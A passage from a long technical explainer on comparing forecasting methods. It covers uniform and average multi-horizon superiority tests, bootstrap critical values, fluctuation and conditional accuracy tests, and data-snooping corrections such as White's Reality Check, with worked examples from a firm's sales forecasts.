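A method that is better at every horizon (uniform superiority) is also better on any weighted average of the horizons. A method can be better on a weighted average (average superiority) without being better at every horizon, because a large gain at one horizon can make up for small losses at others. The user therefore has to decide how much each horizon matters when judging average superiority, but not when judging uniform superiority.

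The two test statistics follow the definitions closely. With $n$ origins,

$$t_{\text{unif}}=\min_h\frac{\bar d_h}{\hat\omega_h/\sqrt n},\qquad\qquad t_{\text{avg}}=\frac{\sum_h w_h\,\bar d_h}{\hat\zeta/\sqrt n}$$

The uniform statistic is the smallest of the Diebold-Mariano statistics for the individual horizons. For the average statistic, the analyst takes a weighted average of the four differentials from each origin and runs a Diebold-Mariano test on the resulting series. The long-run standard deviation of that series, $\zeta$, already reflects the correlation between horizons, so that correlation needs no separate estimate. With a single horizon, both statistics equal the ordinary Diebold-Mariano statistic.

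Electricity forecasters use a similar shortcut. *Day-ahead electricity price forecasting with high-dimensional structures* (2018) compares models that forecast all 24 hourly prices of the next day. It tests each hour separately and also computes a single statistic for each pair of models, using all 24 errors from each day.

### The block bootstrap

Quaedvlieg takes the critical values for both statistics from a block bootstrap, which resamples runs of consecutive origins:

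1. Arrange the loss differentials in a table with one row per origin and one column per horizon.
2. Draw blocks of consecutive rows at random, with replacement, and join them until the new table is as long as the original. Whole rows preserve the correlation between horizons, and blocks preserve most of the correlation between neighbouring origins.
3. Average each column of the new table and subtract the original column's average. The results vary around zero, as they would if the methods were equally accurate at every horizon.
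4. Divide each result by a standard error calculated from the spread of the block averages, and keep the smallest ratio. For the average test, do the same with the single weighted series.
5. Repeat many times (Quaedvlieg uses 999). The 5% critical value is the number that only 5% of the resampled statistics exceed.

The 12 three-month differentials between A and B illustrate one draw for a single column. If the blocks have length three and the random starting points are origins 2, 7, 5 and 10, the new series is 41, 21, 11, 1, 21, 31, −9, −19, 1, 11, −9, 1, with an average of 8.5. Subtracting the original average of 11 leaves −2.5. The four block averages are 24.3, 17.7, −9 and 1, which gives a standard error of 6.6 and a resampled statistic of −2.5/6.6 = −0.38.

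Twelve origins are too few for block resampling to work well, since they give only ten possible blocks of three consecutive origins. The problem is worse at longer horizons. Blocks that covered the full overlap between twelve-month forecasts would need about 12 rows, so every resample would be a copy of the original table.

### The critical value for the smallest statistic

The 5% critical value for a one-sided test at one horizon is 1.645 in a large sample. Quaedvlieg's bootstrap gives a lower value for the smallest of several statistics, because the smallest of several random numbers centred on zero is usually negative. If the horizons were independent, all $H$ statistics would exceed a value $c$ with probability $(1-\Phi(c))^H$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Setting this probability to 5% gives a negative critical value when there are five or more horizons.

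Quaedvlieg concludes that a higher average error at one horizon need not rule out uniform superiority. Even a method that is truly better at every horizon will probably do worse at one of 20 by chance. If its worst statistic is −0.5 and the critical value is −1.0, the test still finds it uniformly better.

The intuition about chance is sound, but the critical value is wrong. Monschang, Trede and Wilfling (2023), in *Multi-horizon uniform superior predictive ability revisited*, point out that the bootstrap assumes the two methods tie at every horizon. The null hypothesis is much broader and includes every case in which the new method fails to be better at one or more horizons. If the new method ties at one month and is far better at all the other horizons, the smallest statistic will almost always be the one-month statistic. That statistic behaves like one from an ordinary single-horizon test,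 so it exceeds a low critical value very often.

For independent horizons, the same formula gives the size of the error. The last column below gives the chance of wrongly finding uniform superiority when the methods are equally accurate at one horizon and one of them is much more accurate at the rest.

| Horizons | Critical value if all horizons tie | False finding if only one ties |
|---|---|---|
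| 1 | 1.64 | 5% |
| 4 | 0.07 | 47% |
| 10 | −0.65 | 74% |
| 20 | −1.08 | 86% |

Real horizons are positively correlated, which makes the problem less extreme. In simulations with correlated horizons and 1,000 forecasts, Monschang and colleagues still found false rejection rates far above 5% unless the methods were equally accurate at all or nearly all horizons. They prove that the right critical value is the ordinary 1.645, however many horizons there are. An analyst can therefore claim uniform superiority only if the method is significantly better in a separate one-sided test at every horizon. These tests need no Bonferroni correction, because a method has to pass all of them and extra horizons make a lucky pass less likely. The journal that had published Quaedvlieg's tests published a peer-reviewed version of Monschang and colleagues' correction to them in January 2026.

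A column in which the method has the higher error always prevents a finding of uniform superiority, but it doesn't prove that the method is worse there. A method that is truly better in every column can easily fail the corrected test. With four independent columns and an 80% chance of detecting the difference in each, the chance of passing all four is only 41%.

The average test doesn't have this flaw. It tests only the weighted average gap, and whenever that gap is zero, the statistic has the same large-sample distribution regardless of the gaps at individual horizons.

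### When more horizons help

Quaedvlieg simulated the losses of two models with 250, 500 and 1,000 forecasts and up to 20 horizons, running each setting 10,000 times. He chose the correlations to resemble a comparison of two simple autoregressive models, with 0.60 between the first two horizons, 0.95 between the last two and 0.10 between the first and the last. When the models were equally accurate at all horizons, all the tests rejected about 5% of the time, but the uniform test's critical value is right only in that situation.

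Another of Quaedvlieg's simulations shows the flaw. One model was worse at the first horizon and better at all the others, so it was not uniformly better. With 20 horizons and a moderate gap, the uniform test still found it uniformly better in 18% to 20% of samples. He attributed this to a loss small enough to pass for random variation, but the false finding rate was about four times the nominal one.

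Adding horizons improved the average test in the main simulations, where both the gap and the noise grew with the horizon. The table shows how often each test detected a moderate gap with 500 forecasts.

| Longest horizon | Test at that horizon only | Average test over all horizons up to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 49% | 54% |
| 10 | 44% | 62% |
| 20 | 36% | 62% |

Extra horizons can also reduce power, the chance of detecting a real gap. Suppose C leads by 10 units at both one and twelve months, with standard errors of 5 and 15 units and a correlation of 0.5 between the two estimates. At one month alone, the statistic is 2.0. The equal-weighted average gap is still 10 units, but the noisier twelve-month estimate raises its standard error to 9.0 and lowers the statistic to 1.1.

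In Quaedvlieg's simulations, the power of the uniform test fell from 47% at one horizon to 20% at 20 horizons when the gap stayed constant and the noise grew quickly. When the gap started smaller but grew, and the noise stayed constant, it rose from 10% to 63%. Power rose because the critical value fell as horizons were added. With the corrected critical value, adding a horizon can't increase the test's power, because it can't raise the minimum that the test uses.

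Quaedvlieg mentions that the average test can use "efficient" weights, which are smaller for noisier horizons. These make a gap in accuracy easier to detect, but they also change the hypothesis being tested. A firm whose largest cost depends on a noisy twelve-month forecast would be testing an average that gives that forecast little weight.

### Direct and iterated forecasts of 170 series

Quaedvlieg also applied the tests to 170 monthly US economic series from 1959 to 2002, which Marcellino, Stock and Watson had used in 2006 to compare two ways of forecasting several months ahead. An iterated forecast comes from a one-month model that uses each forecast as input for the next. A direct forecast comes from a separate equation for each horizon. The two are identical at one month, so Quaedvlieg compared their squared errors at 2 to 24 months.

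The models used the latest 120 months of data at each forecast origin because Quaedvlieg's theory covers fixed-length rolling training windows and models fitted only once, but not growing training sets. The firm's training data grow from 73 to 84 months, so the theory does not formally cover its comparison, though such small growth should matter little.

Testing each horizon separately gave unstable results. With models that used the last four months of data, iterated forecasts were significantly better for almost half of the series at 19 months but for only about 30% at 20 months. For the earnings of production workers, direct forecasts did better at most of the 23 horizons, but only six of the differences were significant, and six of the other 17 favoured iterated forecasts. Someone reporting only four horizons could have reached several different conclusions about this series, depending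 on which four they chose.

The average test over all 23 horizons favoured iterated forecasts for 50% to 70% of the series, depending on the method used to choose the number of lags. It favoured direct forecasts only about as often as expected by chance. This is good evidence that iterated forecasts are usually at least as accurate as direct ones, and stronger evidence than most of the single-horizon results.

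The uniform test favoured iterated forecasts for about 20% of the series, but that figure is probably too high because it relies on the faulty critical values. Monschang and colleagues reran the test on the four series that Quaedvlieg had discussed in detail. He had found uniform superiority in all four, including an employment series in which direct forecasts did better at two months. With the correct critical value, only two results remained significant, one for the ratio of inventories to sales and the other for the six-month Treasury bill rate. Both were for a maximum horizon of two months, where the test covers only one horizon and is an ordinary Diebold-Mariano test.

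An earlier warning was that, in three cases in the original results, the tests supported uniform superiority but not average superiority, which is the weaker claim. This can't happen with the corrected critical value if both tests use the same normal critical value and a consistent variance formula, because the standard error of an average is never larger than the average of the standard errors.

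### B against C

Neither B nor C has the lower error in every column of the firm's table, so neither can pass the uniform test for superiority. B has the lower error at all three shorter horizons, but uniform superiority over those three would require a significant lead at six months. B's lead there is only 2 units, which is significant only if its standard error is below about 1.2 units. By comparison, the standard error for A and B at three months was between 5 and 9 units, depending on the method.

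The corrected test is more useful for comparing the methods with the baseline. Only C has a lower error than the seasonal naive forecast at all four horizons, by 98, 47, 26 and 13 units. A and B do worse than the baseline at twelve months, so neither can pass the test.

The average test can rank B and C, but the result depends on the weights. C leads if the four columns count equally, while B leads if the weights reflect the firm's 12 reorders and one contract a year and a unit of error costs the same in each. The two methods tie when a unit of error costs 1.5 times as much in the contract as in a reorder, and C leads when the ratio is higher. A test can measure how uncertain the weighted gap is for given weights, but it can't determine which weights are right. The firm should set them before seeing the results, since trying several sets and reporting the one with the smallest p-value brings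 back the multiple-testing problem.

With 12 origins, the analyst can't test the weighted gap reliably either. The usual variance formula gives exactly zero for any average that includes the twelve-month column, as it does for that column alone. Leaving out that column would make a test possible but would also remove the only horizon at which C leads.

Monschang and colleagues suggest a compromise that needs no weights. They sort each method's errors from smallest to largest and compare the running totals. One method is better than another if its running total is never higher and is lower at least once. B's totals are 148, 347, 571 and 842, and C's are 152, 355, 581 and 820, so neither beats the other. A's totals are 150, 360, 588 and 850, so B beats A despite having a larger error at twelve months. Monschang and colleagues leave the statistical test for this rule to future work.

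### GDP forecasts averaged over eight horizons

Krüger and Plett (2024), in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, show how much an average test can depend on the variance estimate. They study forecasts of growth and inflation in a given calendar year, which forecasters revise as the year approaches and passes. They build 80% prediction intervals from past forecast errors and compare them with intervals derived from the probabilities that participants report in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. Their loss is the interval score, the width of the interval plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it.

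They first tested eight horizons separately, from 6.5 to 97.5 weeks before the end of the target year, with a Bonferroni correction. Their intervals were significantly better at the three shortest horizons for gross domestic product (GDP) and at four of the five shortest for inflation. They then averaged the score differences over the eight horizons with equal weights. This average requires all eight scores for a year, so the sample shrank to 33 years, compared with 36 to 42 in the separate tests.

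| Variance method | p-value, GDP | p-value, inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation-consistent, automatic lags | 0.050 | below 0.001 |
| Diebold-Mariano lags, small-sample correction | 0.047 | below 0.001 |
| Average over a few slow cosine waves | 0.192 | below 0.001 |
| No allowance for autocorrelation | 0.055 | 0.001 |

The choice of method makes no difference for inflation. For GDP, three methods give p-values of about 5% and the slow-wave method gives 19.2%. Part of the difference arises because that method takes its critical values from a t distribution with only four degrees of freedom. A statistic of 1.96 has a p-value of 12% under that distribution, compared with 5% under the normal. The rest comes from the method's larger variance estimate.

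Simulations give reason to take the higher figure seriously. *ForeComp* (2026), which describes a software package for these tests, reports that in simulations with 75 forecasts, the false rejection rate came close to 5% only with critical values that allow for the noisy variance estimate, as Coroneo and Iacone also found. But the autocorrelation in the GDP score differences was close to zero or negative at the four shortest horizons and below 0.36 at the others, so the slow-wave method may be losing power to guard against modest autocorrelation. Krüger and Plett say it isn't obvious which version suits their data best. The intervals based on past errors are probably better for GDP too, but 33 years of data aren't enough to establish this for the average of all eight horizons.

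### Testing for any difference at all

A different kind of joint test checks whether two methods differ at any horizon, in either direction. *Evaluating Forecasts at Multiple Horizons*, a recent paper in the *Journal of Forecasting*, extends the Diebold-Mariano test in this way with a Mahalanobis distance. This measures how far a set of averages is from zero, allowing for their variances and correlations. In its general form, with $\bar{\mathbf d}$ for the list of mean differentials and $\hat\Omega$ for their estimated long-run covariance matrix,

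$$D^2=n\,\bar{\mathbf d}^{\top}\hat\Omega^{-1}\,\bar{\mathbf d}$$

With one horizon, this is the square of the Diebold-Mariano statistic. The extension also allows for overlapping forecasts and autocorrelation.

Suppose two horizons each have a Diebold-Mariano statistic of 1.5 in favour of the same method, and the correlation between them is 0.8. Then $D^2$ is 2.5, well below the usual large-sample critical value of 5.99. If the statistics are instead 1.5 and −1.5, $D^2$ is 22.5. Two strongly correlated columns should move together, so opposite signs are much stronger evidence of a real difference than matching signs. The test is therefore good at detecting methods that do better at different horizons, such as B and C, but a significant result doesn't show which one to use.

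Estimating the covariance matrix also takes a lot of data. There are 10 variances and covariances to estimate for four horizons and 300 for 24 horizons, each with its own autocorrelation. Quaedvlieg avoided the full matrix for this reason. The simulation results in the *Journal of Forecasting* paper were promising mainly when data were plentiful, so the firm's 12 origins are too few.

*Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) instead uses a one-sided test of whether a candidate method did better than its rival in at least one combination of horizon and stretch of months. To allow for the number of combinations searched, the test compares the largest result with a bootstrap critical value. A significant result would show that the candidate is sometimes better, which is a much weaker claim than uniform or average superiority.

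### Several horizons and several methods

Quaedvlieg extends both tests to more than two methods by adapting the model confidence set, a procedure that narrows a list of methods to a set containing the best one with a stated probability. For each pair, the analyst computes the uniform or average statistic and subtracts its bootstrap critical value. The pair with the largest excess is the strongest evidence of a difference. If that excess is larger than chance would explain, the analyst removes a method and repeats the test on the rest. Judging the excess requires a second bootstrap inside the first, because each pair has its own critical value. The extra computing is manageable because the bootstrap resamples only the losses, without refitting any models.

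He tested the procedure on ten simulated models, one of which was best, at a confidence level of 80%. With 500 forecasts and a moderate gap, the final set included an average of 1.5 inferior models when the procedure used one horizon, 0.4 when it used five and 0.1 when it used 20. The best model stayed in the set at least 93% of the time.

Quaedvlieg notes that going from one horizon to five helped far more than going from 250 forecasts to 1,000. That comparison is weak evidence about longer test periods. In his design, the gaps between models shrink with the square root of the number of forecasts, so quadrupling the forecasts halves the gaps and cancels most of the benefit. If the gaps had stayed fixed, the extra forecasts would have helped considerably.

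The uniform version of the set also uses the critical values that Monschang and colleagues showed to be too low, so it can remove methods without enough evidence. They consider their corrected rule a natural replacement, but expect it to distinguish between few methods in practice because uniform superiority is hard to establish. For a table with many methods and several horizons, the average version with weights fixed in advance is safer.

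## Checking whether a ranking holds from one period to another

At three months, B led A by an average of 26 units at the first four forecast origins and 3.5 at the other eight. The first four therefore account for 104 of the 132 units in B's total advantage. If the test had started four months later, the two methods would have looked nearly equal in the table. Most of the tests described so far use only the average gap over the whole test period, so they can't detect that the gap shrank.

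An analyst can check whether a ranking holds across periods by plotting the running total of the loss differentials, reporting the gap in mean absolute error for separate sub-periods, and testing whether that gap varies more than chance would explain.

### The running total and the sub-periods

| Origin | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
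| B's lead over A | 31 | 41 | 21 | 11 | −9 | −19 | 1 | 21 | 31 | 11 | −9 | 1 |
| Running total | 31 | 72 | 93 | 104 | 95 | 76 | 77 | 98 | 129 | 140 | 131 | 132 |

On a plot of the running total, the line rises while B is closer and falls while A is closer. A steady lead for B would give a roughly straight line climbing 11 units per origin. The actual line reaches 104 by the fourth origin, drops to 76, and doesn't pass 104 again until the ninth. The slope matters more than the height, because the height at any point includes every earlier gain.

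If the analyst plots errors for several horizons, the horizontal axis should show the month being forecast, so that errors from the same shock appear at the same point on the axis.

Running totals are easy to over-read, since even the running total of fair coin tosses has long rises and falls. The gap by sub-period is a useful complement, provided the boundaries don't come from the plot. Cutting the 12 origins into equal thirds gives this:

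| Origins (end of month) | Months forecast | B's average lead | Origins at which B was closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73–76 | 76–79 | 26 | 4 of 4 |
| 77–80 | 80–83 | −1.5 | 2 of 4 |
| 81–84 | 84–87 | 8.5 | 3 of 4 |

Each third covers a different part of the year, so B may be better in just one season. With a longer test, whole years (or decades, as in the comparison of survey forecasts) would make better sub-periods. Each average also uses only four forecasts. The long-run variance of 550 from the Diebold-Mariano calculation gives each average a standard error of about 12 units, so the three averages could easily differ this much by chance.

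### Why a sub-period chosen from the plot needs a different p-value

An analyst who had seen the plot might test only the first four origins. The statistic would be $104/\sqrt{4\times550}=2.22$, with an ordinary p-value of 0.03. That p-value is the probability of a lead this large in four origins chosen in advance. The analyst instead chose the four with the largest lead, and the largest of several leads is more likely to be this big.

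There are nine runs of four consecutive origins, three of which don't overlap. If the two methods were equally accurate and those three runs were independent, the chance that at least one would reach 2.22 in either direction would be 8%. For all nine runs the chance is higher, but at most 24%. If the analyst would have accepted any run of three or more origins, there were 55 candidate runs at each horizon and 220 across the four horizons.

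The boundary between test periods is easier to justify if there is an outside reason for it. If a competitor opened next door in month 80, for example, the four forecasts behind B's lead would be exactly those for months before the opening. But a firm can find some event near almost any month, so the reason is convincing only if the analyst wrote it down before looking at the errors.

The same problem arises in choosing where the test period begins, so the firm fixed its origins in advance. Smetanina (2018), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests*, illustrates the problem with two models of the daily variance of IBM's share returns from 2006 to 2016, and calls the result's dependence on the splitting point arbitrary.

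### The fluctuation test

Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, proposed a test that allows for the search. The fluctuation test works as follows:

1. Compute the loss differential at every origin and estimate the long-run variance $\hat\omega^2$ from the whole test period.
2. Choose a window of $m$ consecutive origins, as a share of the $n$ origins in the test.
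3. Slide the window forward one origin at a time and compute the statistic below for each starting point $s$.
4. Take the largest absolute value.
5. Compare it with a critical value that allows for the search over all windows and depends on $m/n$.

$$F_s=\frac{1}{\hat\omega\sqrt m}\sum_{t=s}^{s+m-1}d_t$$

The null hypothesis is that the two methods are equally accurate at every origin. With windows of four origins, the test statistic for the sales data starts at 2.22, falls to −0.34 at the fourth window and rises to 1.36 at the seventh. Testing three separate windows would require a critical value of 2.39, and testing nine overlapping windows requires a higher one, so the test doesn't reject the null hypothesis. Twelve origins are also too few to rely on the test's large-sample theory.

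The result of the fluctuation test depends on the window length and the number of lags in the variance. According to R Documentation's *Fluctuation Test*, the function in the R package murphydiagram accepts windows from 10% to 90% of the test period and uses zero lags by default. With no lags, the largest sales statistic would rise from 2.22 to 2.92. A long window averages away a short lead, while a short one makes the statistics noisy. Trying several window lengths and reporting the best result would be another uncorrected search.

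Rossi (2019), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, applies the fluctuation test to monthly forecasts of the exchange rate between the British pound and the US dollar since 1973. One forecast uses the difference between the two countries' interest rates, and the other predicts no change. Their average squared errors are almost equal, 0.0249 and 0.0245, and tests on the average find no significant difference. The fluctuation test shows that the interest-rate forecast was better in the mid-1980s but not afterwards. Rossi also describes Giacomini and Rossi's one-time reversal test, which suits a single abrupt change. It splits the test period at every candidate date, tests whether the gap is zero on both sides, and keeps the largest result.

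A significant fluctuation test does not by itself show that the ranking changed, because a method with a steady lead would also exceed the critical value. The null hypothesis in a test for change is that the gap is constant, whatever its size. Martins and Perron (2015), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, recommend standard tests for a break in the mean of the differentials. Another option is to measure how far the running total of the differentials departs from a straight line drawn from zero to its end point. For A and B the largest distance is 60 units. Dividing by $\sqrt{12\times550}$ gives 0.74, well below the usual large-sample 5% critical value of 1.36, so the sales data give little evidence that B's lead changed. *Robust Inference under Time-Varying Volatility* develops cumulative-sum tests of this general kind that remain valid when the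 volatility of the differentials changes over time.

Rossi stresses that analysts should test for changes in the forecast losses, not in the models' parameters. Suppose method B is method A plus a promotion effect. If the firm stops running promotions, B's lead in accuracy disappears even though the effect of a promotion on sales has not changed. Changes in parameters can also cancel out and leave the accuracy of both methods unchanged.

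### When the lead changes hands and the average gap is zero

A changing lead also distorts the ordinary Diebold-Mariano test. Suppose B beats A by 10 units a month for two years and then loses by 10 a month for two years. The average gap is zero, but the usual variance formula measures each month's gap from that average, so a steady 10-unit lead counts as noise. Neighbouring months deviate in the same direction, which also raises the autocovariances. The standard error is then too large, and the test almost never rejects equal accuracy.

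Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024), in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, work out the size of the effect. Let $V$ be the variance over time of the expected differential, $b$ the bandwidth (roughly, how many lags the formula includes) and $\lambda$ a constant that depends on how it weights them. In a long test the variance estimate is close to

$$\omega^2+(1+2\lambda b)\,V$$

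In theory $b$ has to grow with the number of forecasts, so whenever $V$ is positive the estimate grows without limit and the false rejection rate falls to zero. The table shows this rate at a nominal 5% level in simulations with 150 independent differentials. The expected gap moved smoothly from favouring one method to favouring the other, and the column headings give its size at each end in standard deviations of the noise.

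| Test | No change | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.0% | 4.2% | 2.4% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Modified | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 4.9% | 4.9% |

The inflated standard error that makes false rejections rare also makes real differences harder to detect. If B is better on average but its lead varies, the standard test can miss the difference.

The modified statistic keeps the same numerator, the mean differential. Its variance is based on how far each differential falls from a weighted average of its neighbours in time, which follows the changing lead. In simulations with a stable lead, the two tests detected real gaps about equally often.

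Harvey and colleagues compared two forecasts of UK house-price growth over 132 quarters from 1991 to 2023. One uses past growth in the rent-to-price ratio, and the other uses only past house-price growth. The table gives one-sided p-values for absolute error and the estimated variance of one forecast's changing lead over the other, divided by the long-run variance.

| Quarters ahead | Standard test | Modified test | Variation in the lead |
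|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.211 | 0.036 | 2.68 |
| 2 | 0.085 | 0.078 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.074 | 0.032 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.099 | 0.074 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.116 | 0.052 | 0.85 |

The two tests' p-values differ most where the lead varied most. The forecast from past prices was better one quarter ahead, and the forecast from rents was better at the other four horizons. When the researchers compared professional forecasts of US output growth with a simple model, the lead varied much less, and the two tests gave nearly identical results for absolute error at four of five horizons.

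With 75 forecasts and strong positive autocorrelation, the modified test rejected a true hypothesis 8.8% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the standard test. With the firm's 12 origins, the recommended smoothing would give most of the weight to each month and its immediate neighbours, so much of the noise would look like changes in the lead.

The hypothesis also concerns only the average gap over the test period. In the house-price data, the rent forecast was better in roughly the first third of the period and again near the end, with little difference in between. A forecaster can't infer from a significant average gap which of those stretches next year will resemble.

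### Predicting which method will do better

A conditional test checks whether anything known at the forecast origin predicts the coming differential. The analyst chooses one or more such variables, such as whether a promotion is planned or which method has done better recently. Equal conditional accuracy means that the differential averages zero whatever the values of those variables. In Giacomini and White's version, the analyst multiplies each differential separately by a constant and by each chosen variable, then tests whether the products all average zero, using the same Mahalanobis distance as the joint test over several horizons.

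Two methods can be equally accurate on average and still fail this test. In an example from Harvey and colleagues, each differential equals a fraction of the previous one plus noise. If the fraction is 0.6 and B led by 20 units last month, its expected lead is 12 units this month and about 7 the next, although its long-run average lead is zero. The process stays the same over time, but a forecaster who knows last month's result can predict which method will do better.

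In the sales example, the latest three-month-ahead forecast that can be scored at any origin is the one made three months earlier. Pairing each differential with the one from three months earlier gives nine pairs, with a correlation of −0.75. A line fitted to these pairs predicts that A will lead by about 6 units after B has led by 31. Switching to whichever method was closer on the latest scored forecast would have meant using A at the eighth and ninth origins, where B was closer by 21 and 31 units. The correlation probably means little, since it comes from nine overlapping pairs and two waves in the differentials, but the example shows that a method's recent lead need not continue.

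A conditional test is useful when the analyst has many forecasts and a specific variable in mind. It is a weak general check because equal conditional accuracy hardly ever holds, as Zhu and Timmermann showed, and the test's power is typically low, as McCracken (2020) finds in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that the ranking is stable.

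Revisions to the data can also make a ranking appear to change. The latest figures are often provisional, and Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021), in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*, prove that comparisons by absolute error can be wrong even if the provisional figures are right on average. Suppose true sales are 100, but the first count is 90 nine times out of ten and 190 otherwise, so it averages 100. A perfect forecast of 100 then has an MAE of 18 against the first counts, while a forecast of 90 has an MAE of 10. Mean squared error still favours the forecast of 100 by 100, the same margin as on the true figures. An analyst who compares sub-periods by MAE should therefore use final figures throughout.

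### Searching over start, end and horizon

The fluctuation test uses one window length and one horizon. The 2026 paper *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* removes both restrictions with its scan test, a one-sided test that searches for a stretch of months and a horizon at which a candidate forecast beats its rival. The researchers forecast UK monthly inflation up to 24 months ahead. A "micro" forecast uses statistics on the price changes of individual products, a "macro" forecast uses 36 economic and financial series, and a univariate forecast uses only past inflation.

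The test examines every interval of 6 to 12 consecutive months between January 2007 and November 2024. That makes 1,449 intervals and, with 24 horizons, 34,776 combinations from 215 months of data. For each combination, let $S$ be the sum of the differentials in the interval, $L$ its length, and $Q$ the sum of squared deviations from the interval's mean. The statistic is

$$T=\frac{S}{L^{1/2-\gamma}\,Q^{\gamma}}$$

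Setting $\gamma=1/2$ would scale each interval entirely by its own variation, so six differentials that happened to be similar would produce a tiny denominator and a huge statistic. Setting $\gamma=0$ would ignore the interval's own variation. The researchers chose 0.1 because it avoided excess rejections most consistently in simulations based on the actual differentials. Existing tests rejected far too often on intervals this short.

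The scan statistic is the largest of the 34,776 values. To estimate how large it would be by chance, the researchers multiply each month's deviations from the interval mean by a random normal number, using the same number at every horizon. They recompute all the statistics, keep the largest, and repeat this 4,999 times. The p-value is approximately the share of these maxima that exceed the real one. Each simulated maximum comes from the same search, so the p-value accounts for picking the largest of many values. If a preliminary test detects autocorrelation, the researchers use random numbers that are correlated over time.

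The researchers also ran a version that uses the whole period as a single interval but still searches over the 24 horizons. The p-values were:

| Comparison | Some interval of 6–12 months | Whole period |
|---|---|---|
| Macro better than univariate | 0.037 | 0.024 |
| Micro better than univariate | 0.041 | 0.152 |
| Micro better than macro | 0.258 | 0.026 |

They count a forecast as better if either of two tests is significant at 5%, and by that rule the micro forecast beats both the macro and univariate forecasts. But a Bonferroni correction for the two tests would halve the threshold to 2.5%. The micro forecast would then fall just short of significance against the macro forecast and further short against the univariate one, so the evidence that it is sometimes better is only suggestive.

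In 2015–2019 the micro forecast had a higher MAE than the univariate forecast at all 24 horizons, but in 2020–2024 it had a lower MAE at 23 of them, by up to about 40%. Neither forecast predicted the rise in inflation in 2021–2022. The micro forecast did better during the decline of 2023–2024, when the univariate forecast kept predicting high inflation.

At the six-month horizon, the micro forecast was less accurate than the other forecast in the earlier window (MAE of 0.180 against 0.150) but more accurate in the later one (0.340 against 0.427). A single average would have hidden this reversal, because the micro forecast's error is 10% lower over both windows combined. The later window dominates that average because errors were more than twice as large after 2020.

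The researchers then compared two combined forecasts, one with all three components and one without the micro forecast, averaging the differentials over all horizons. Adding the micro forecast made no significant difference in 2015–2019 (p = 0.548) but reduced the MAE by 2.9% on average in 2020–2024 (p = 0.001). These p-values assume that the two windows were fixed in advance. That assumption is partly justified, because in several economic models individual price changes help to predict inflation only after large shocks. But the researchers already knew when inflation had surged, and the sample contains only one such episode, so the p-value of 0.001 is weak evidence of how the forecast would perform in the next one.

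## Comparing many methods at once

Choosing among many methods makes the best result look better than it is, just as choosing among periods or horizons does. The firm has only three candidates and a baseline, but published tables often compare 15 or 20 methods, and automated software can try hundreds. The top method usually ranks first partly by luck, so its lead overstates how well it will do next year.

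### Why the lowest error is too low

Suppose ten methods are equally accurate, and the MAE of each differs from its expected value by independent, normally distributed noise. On average, the lowest of the ten scores will be about 1.54 standard errors below their shared expected value. This gap is 0.56 standard errors with two methods, 1.87 with 20 and 2.51 with 100.

Real methods forecast the same months, so the noise in their scores isn't independent. If each pair of scores has correlation $\rho$, the expected advantage of the lowest score is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times what it would be with independent noise.

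If ten methods in the sales example all had an expected MAE of 210 units at three months, with a standard error of 20 units and a correlation of 0.9 between any two, the gap between any two would have a standard error of 8.9 units. This is close to the 8.56 that the small-sample correction gave for A and B. The lowest of the ten MAEs would average about 200 units, and the highest would average about 19 units more. A lead of 11 units, like B's over A, would therefore be ordinary for the best-scoring of ten equally accurate methods.

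An ordinary test of the difference between two methods doesn't account for choosing them by their results. If an analyst picked the best and worst of ten equally accurate methods and tested the gap between them at the 5% level, the result would be significant about 63% of the time in a large sample.

White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, compares the problem to a newsletter scam. Each week, the sender tells half of a mailing list that the stock market will rise and the other half that it will fall, then keeps only the half that received the correct prediction. If the list starts with 64,000 people, 1,000 of them will have received six correct predictions in a row after six weeks.

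### Whether any method beats the baseline

White's test, the Reality Check, is for an analyst who has compared many methods with one baseline. Let $f_k$ be the baseline's loss minus the loss of method $k$ at the same origin, so that a positive value favours the method. The null hypothesis is that no method has a lower expected loss than the baseline, and the test statistic is the largest average lead over $n$ origins:

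$$H_0:\ \max_k E[f_k]\le 0,\qquad\qquad V=\sqrt n\,\max_k \bar f_k$$

The critical values come from a block bootstrap much like the one for several horizons, with one column per method instead of one per horizon. White uses blocks of random length. In each resample, the analyst subtracts each method's original average lead from its resampled one and keeps the largest difference. The p-value is the share of these maxima that are at least as large as the largest average lead in the original data. Because each resample repeats the search over all methods, the p-value accounts for the number of methods and the correlation between them.

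White tried the Reality Check on daily returns of the S&P 500 share index. He built every linear model with exactly three predictors from a list of 29 technical indicators, such as recent price trends, which gave 3,654 models. The baseline forecast was the average past return. Over 758 days from 1991 to 1994, the best model had a root mean squared error (RMSE) 0.6% below the baseline's. Tested as if it were the only model tried, it had a p-value of 0.107, which some readers would call borderline. The Reality Check, which accounts for all 3,654 models, gave a p-value of 0.367.

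The method also lets researchers continue a search that others started. Someone adding a new model needs only the largest lead so far, the largest lead in each resample, the baseline's forecasts and the random numbers that produced the resamples. Public benchmarks could keep a record of these, since many teams test new methods on the same few datasets, but it would be accurate only if the teams also reported the versions that failed.

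### How poor competitors weaken the Reality Check

The distribution of the largest lead depends on which methods truly tie with the baseline. A method much worse than the baseline will almost never have the largest lead, so it should hardly affect the critical value. Kim (2021) explains in *On the Size Control of the Hybrid Test for Predictive Ability* that White's test instead assumes the worst case, in which every method ties. This keeps false rejections at or below the nominal rate but makes the test conservative whenever some methods are worse than the baseline.

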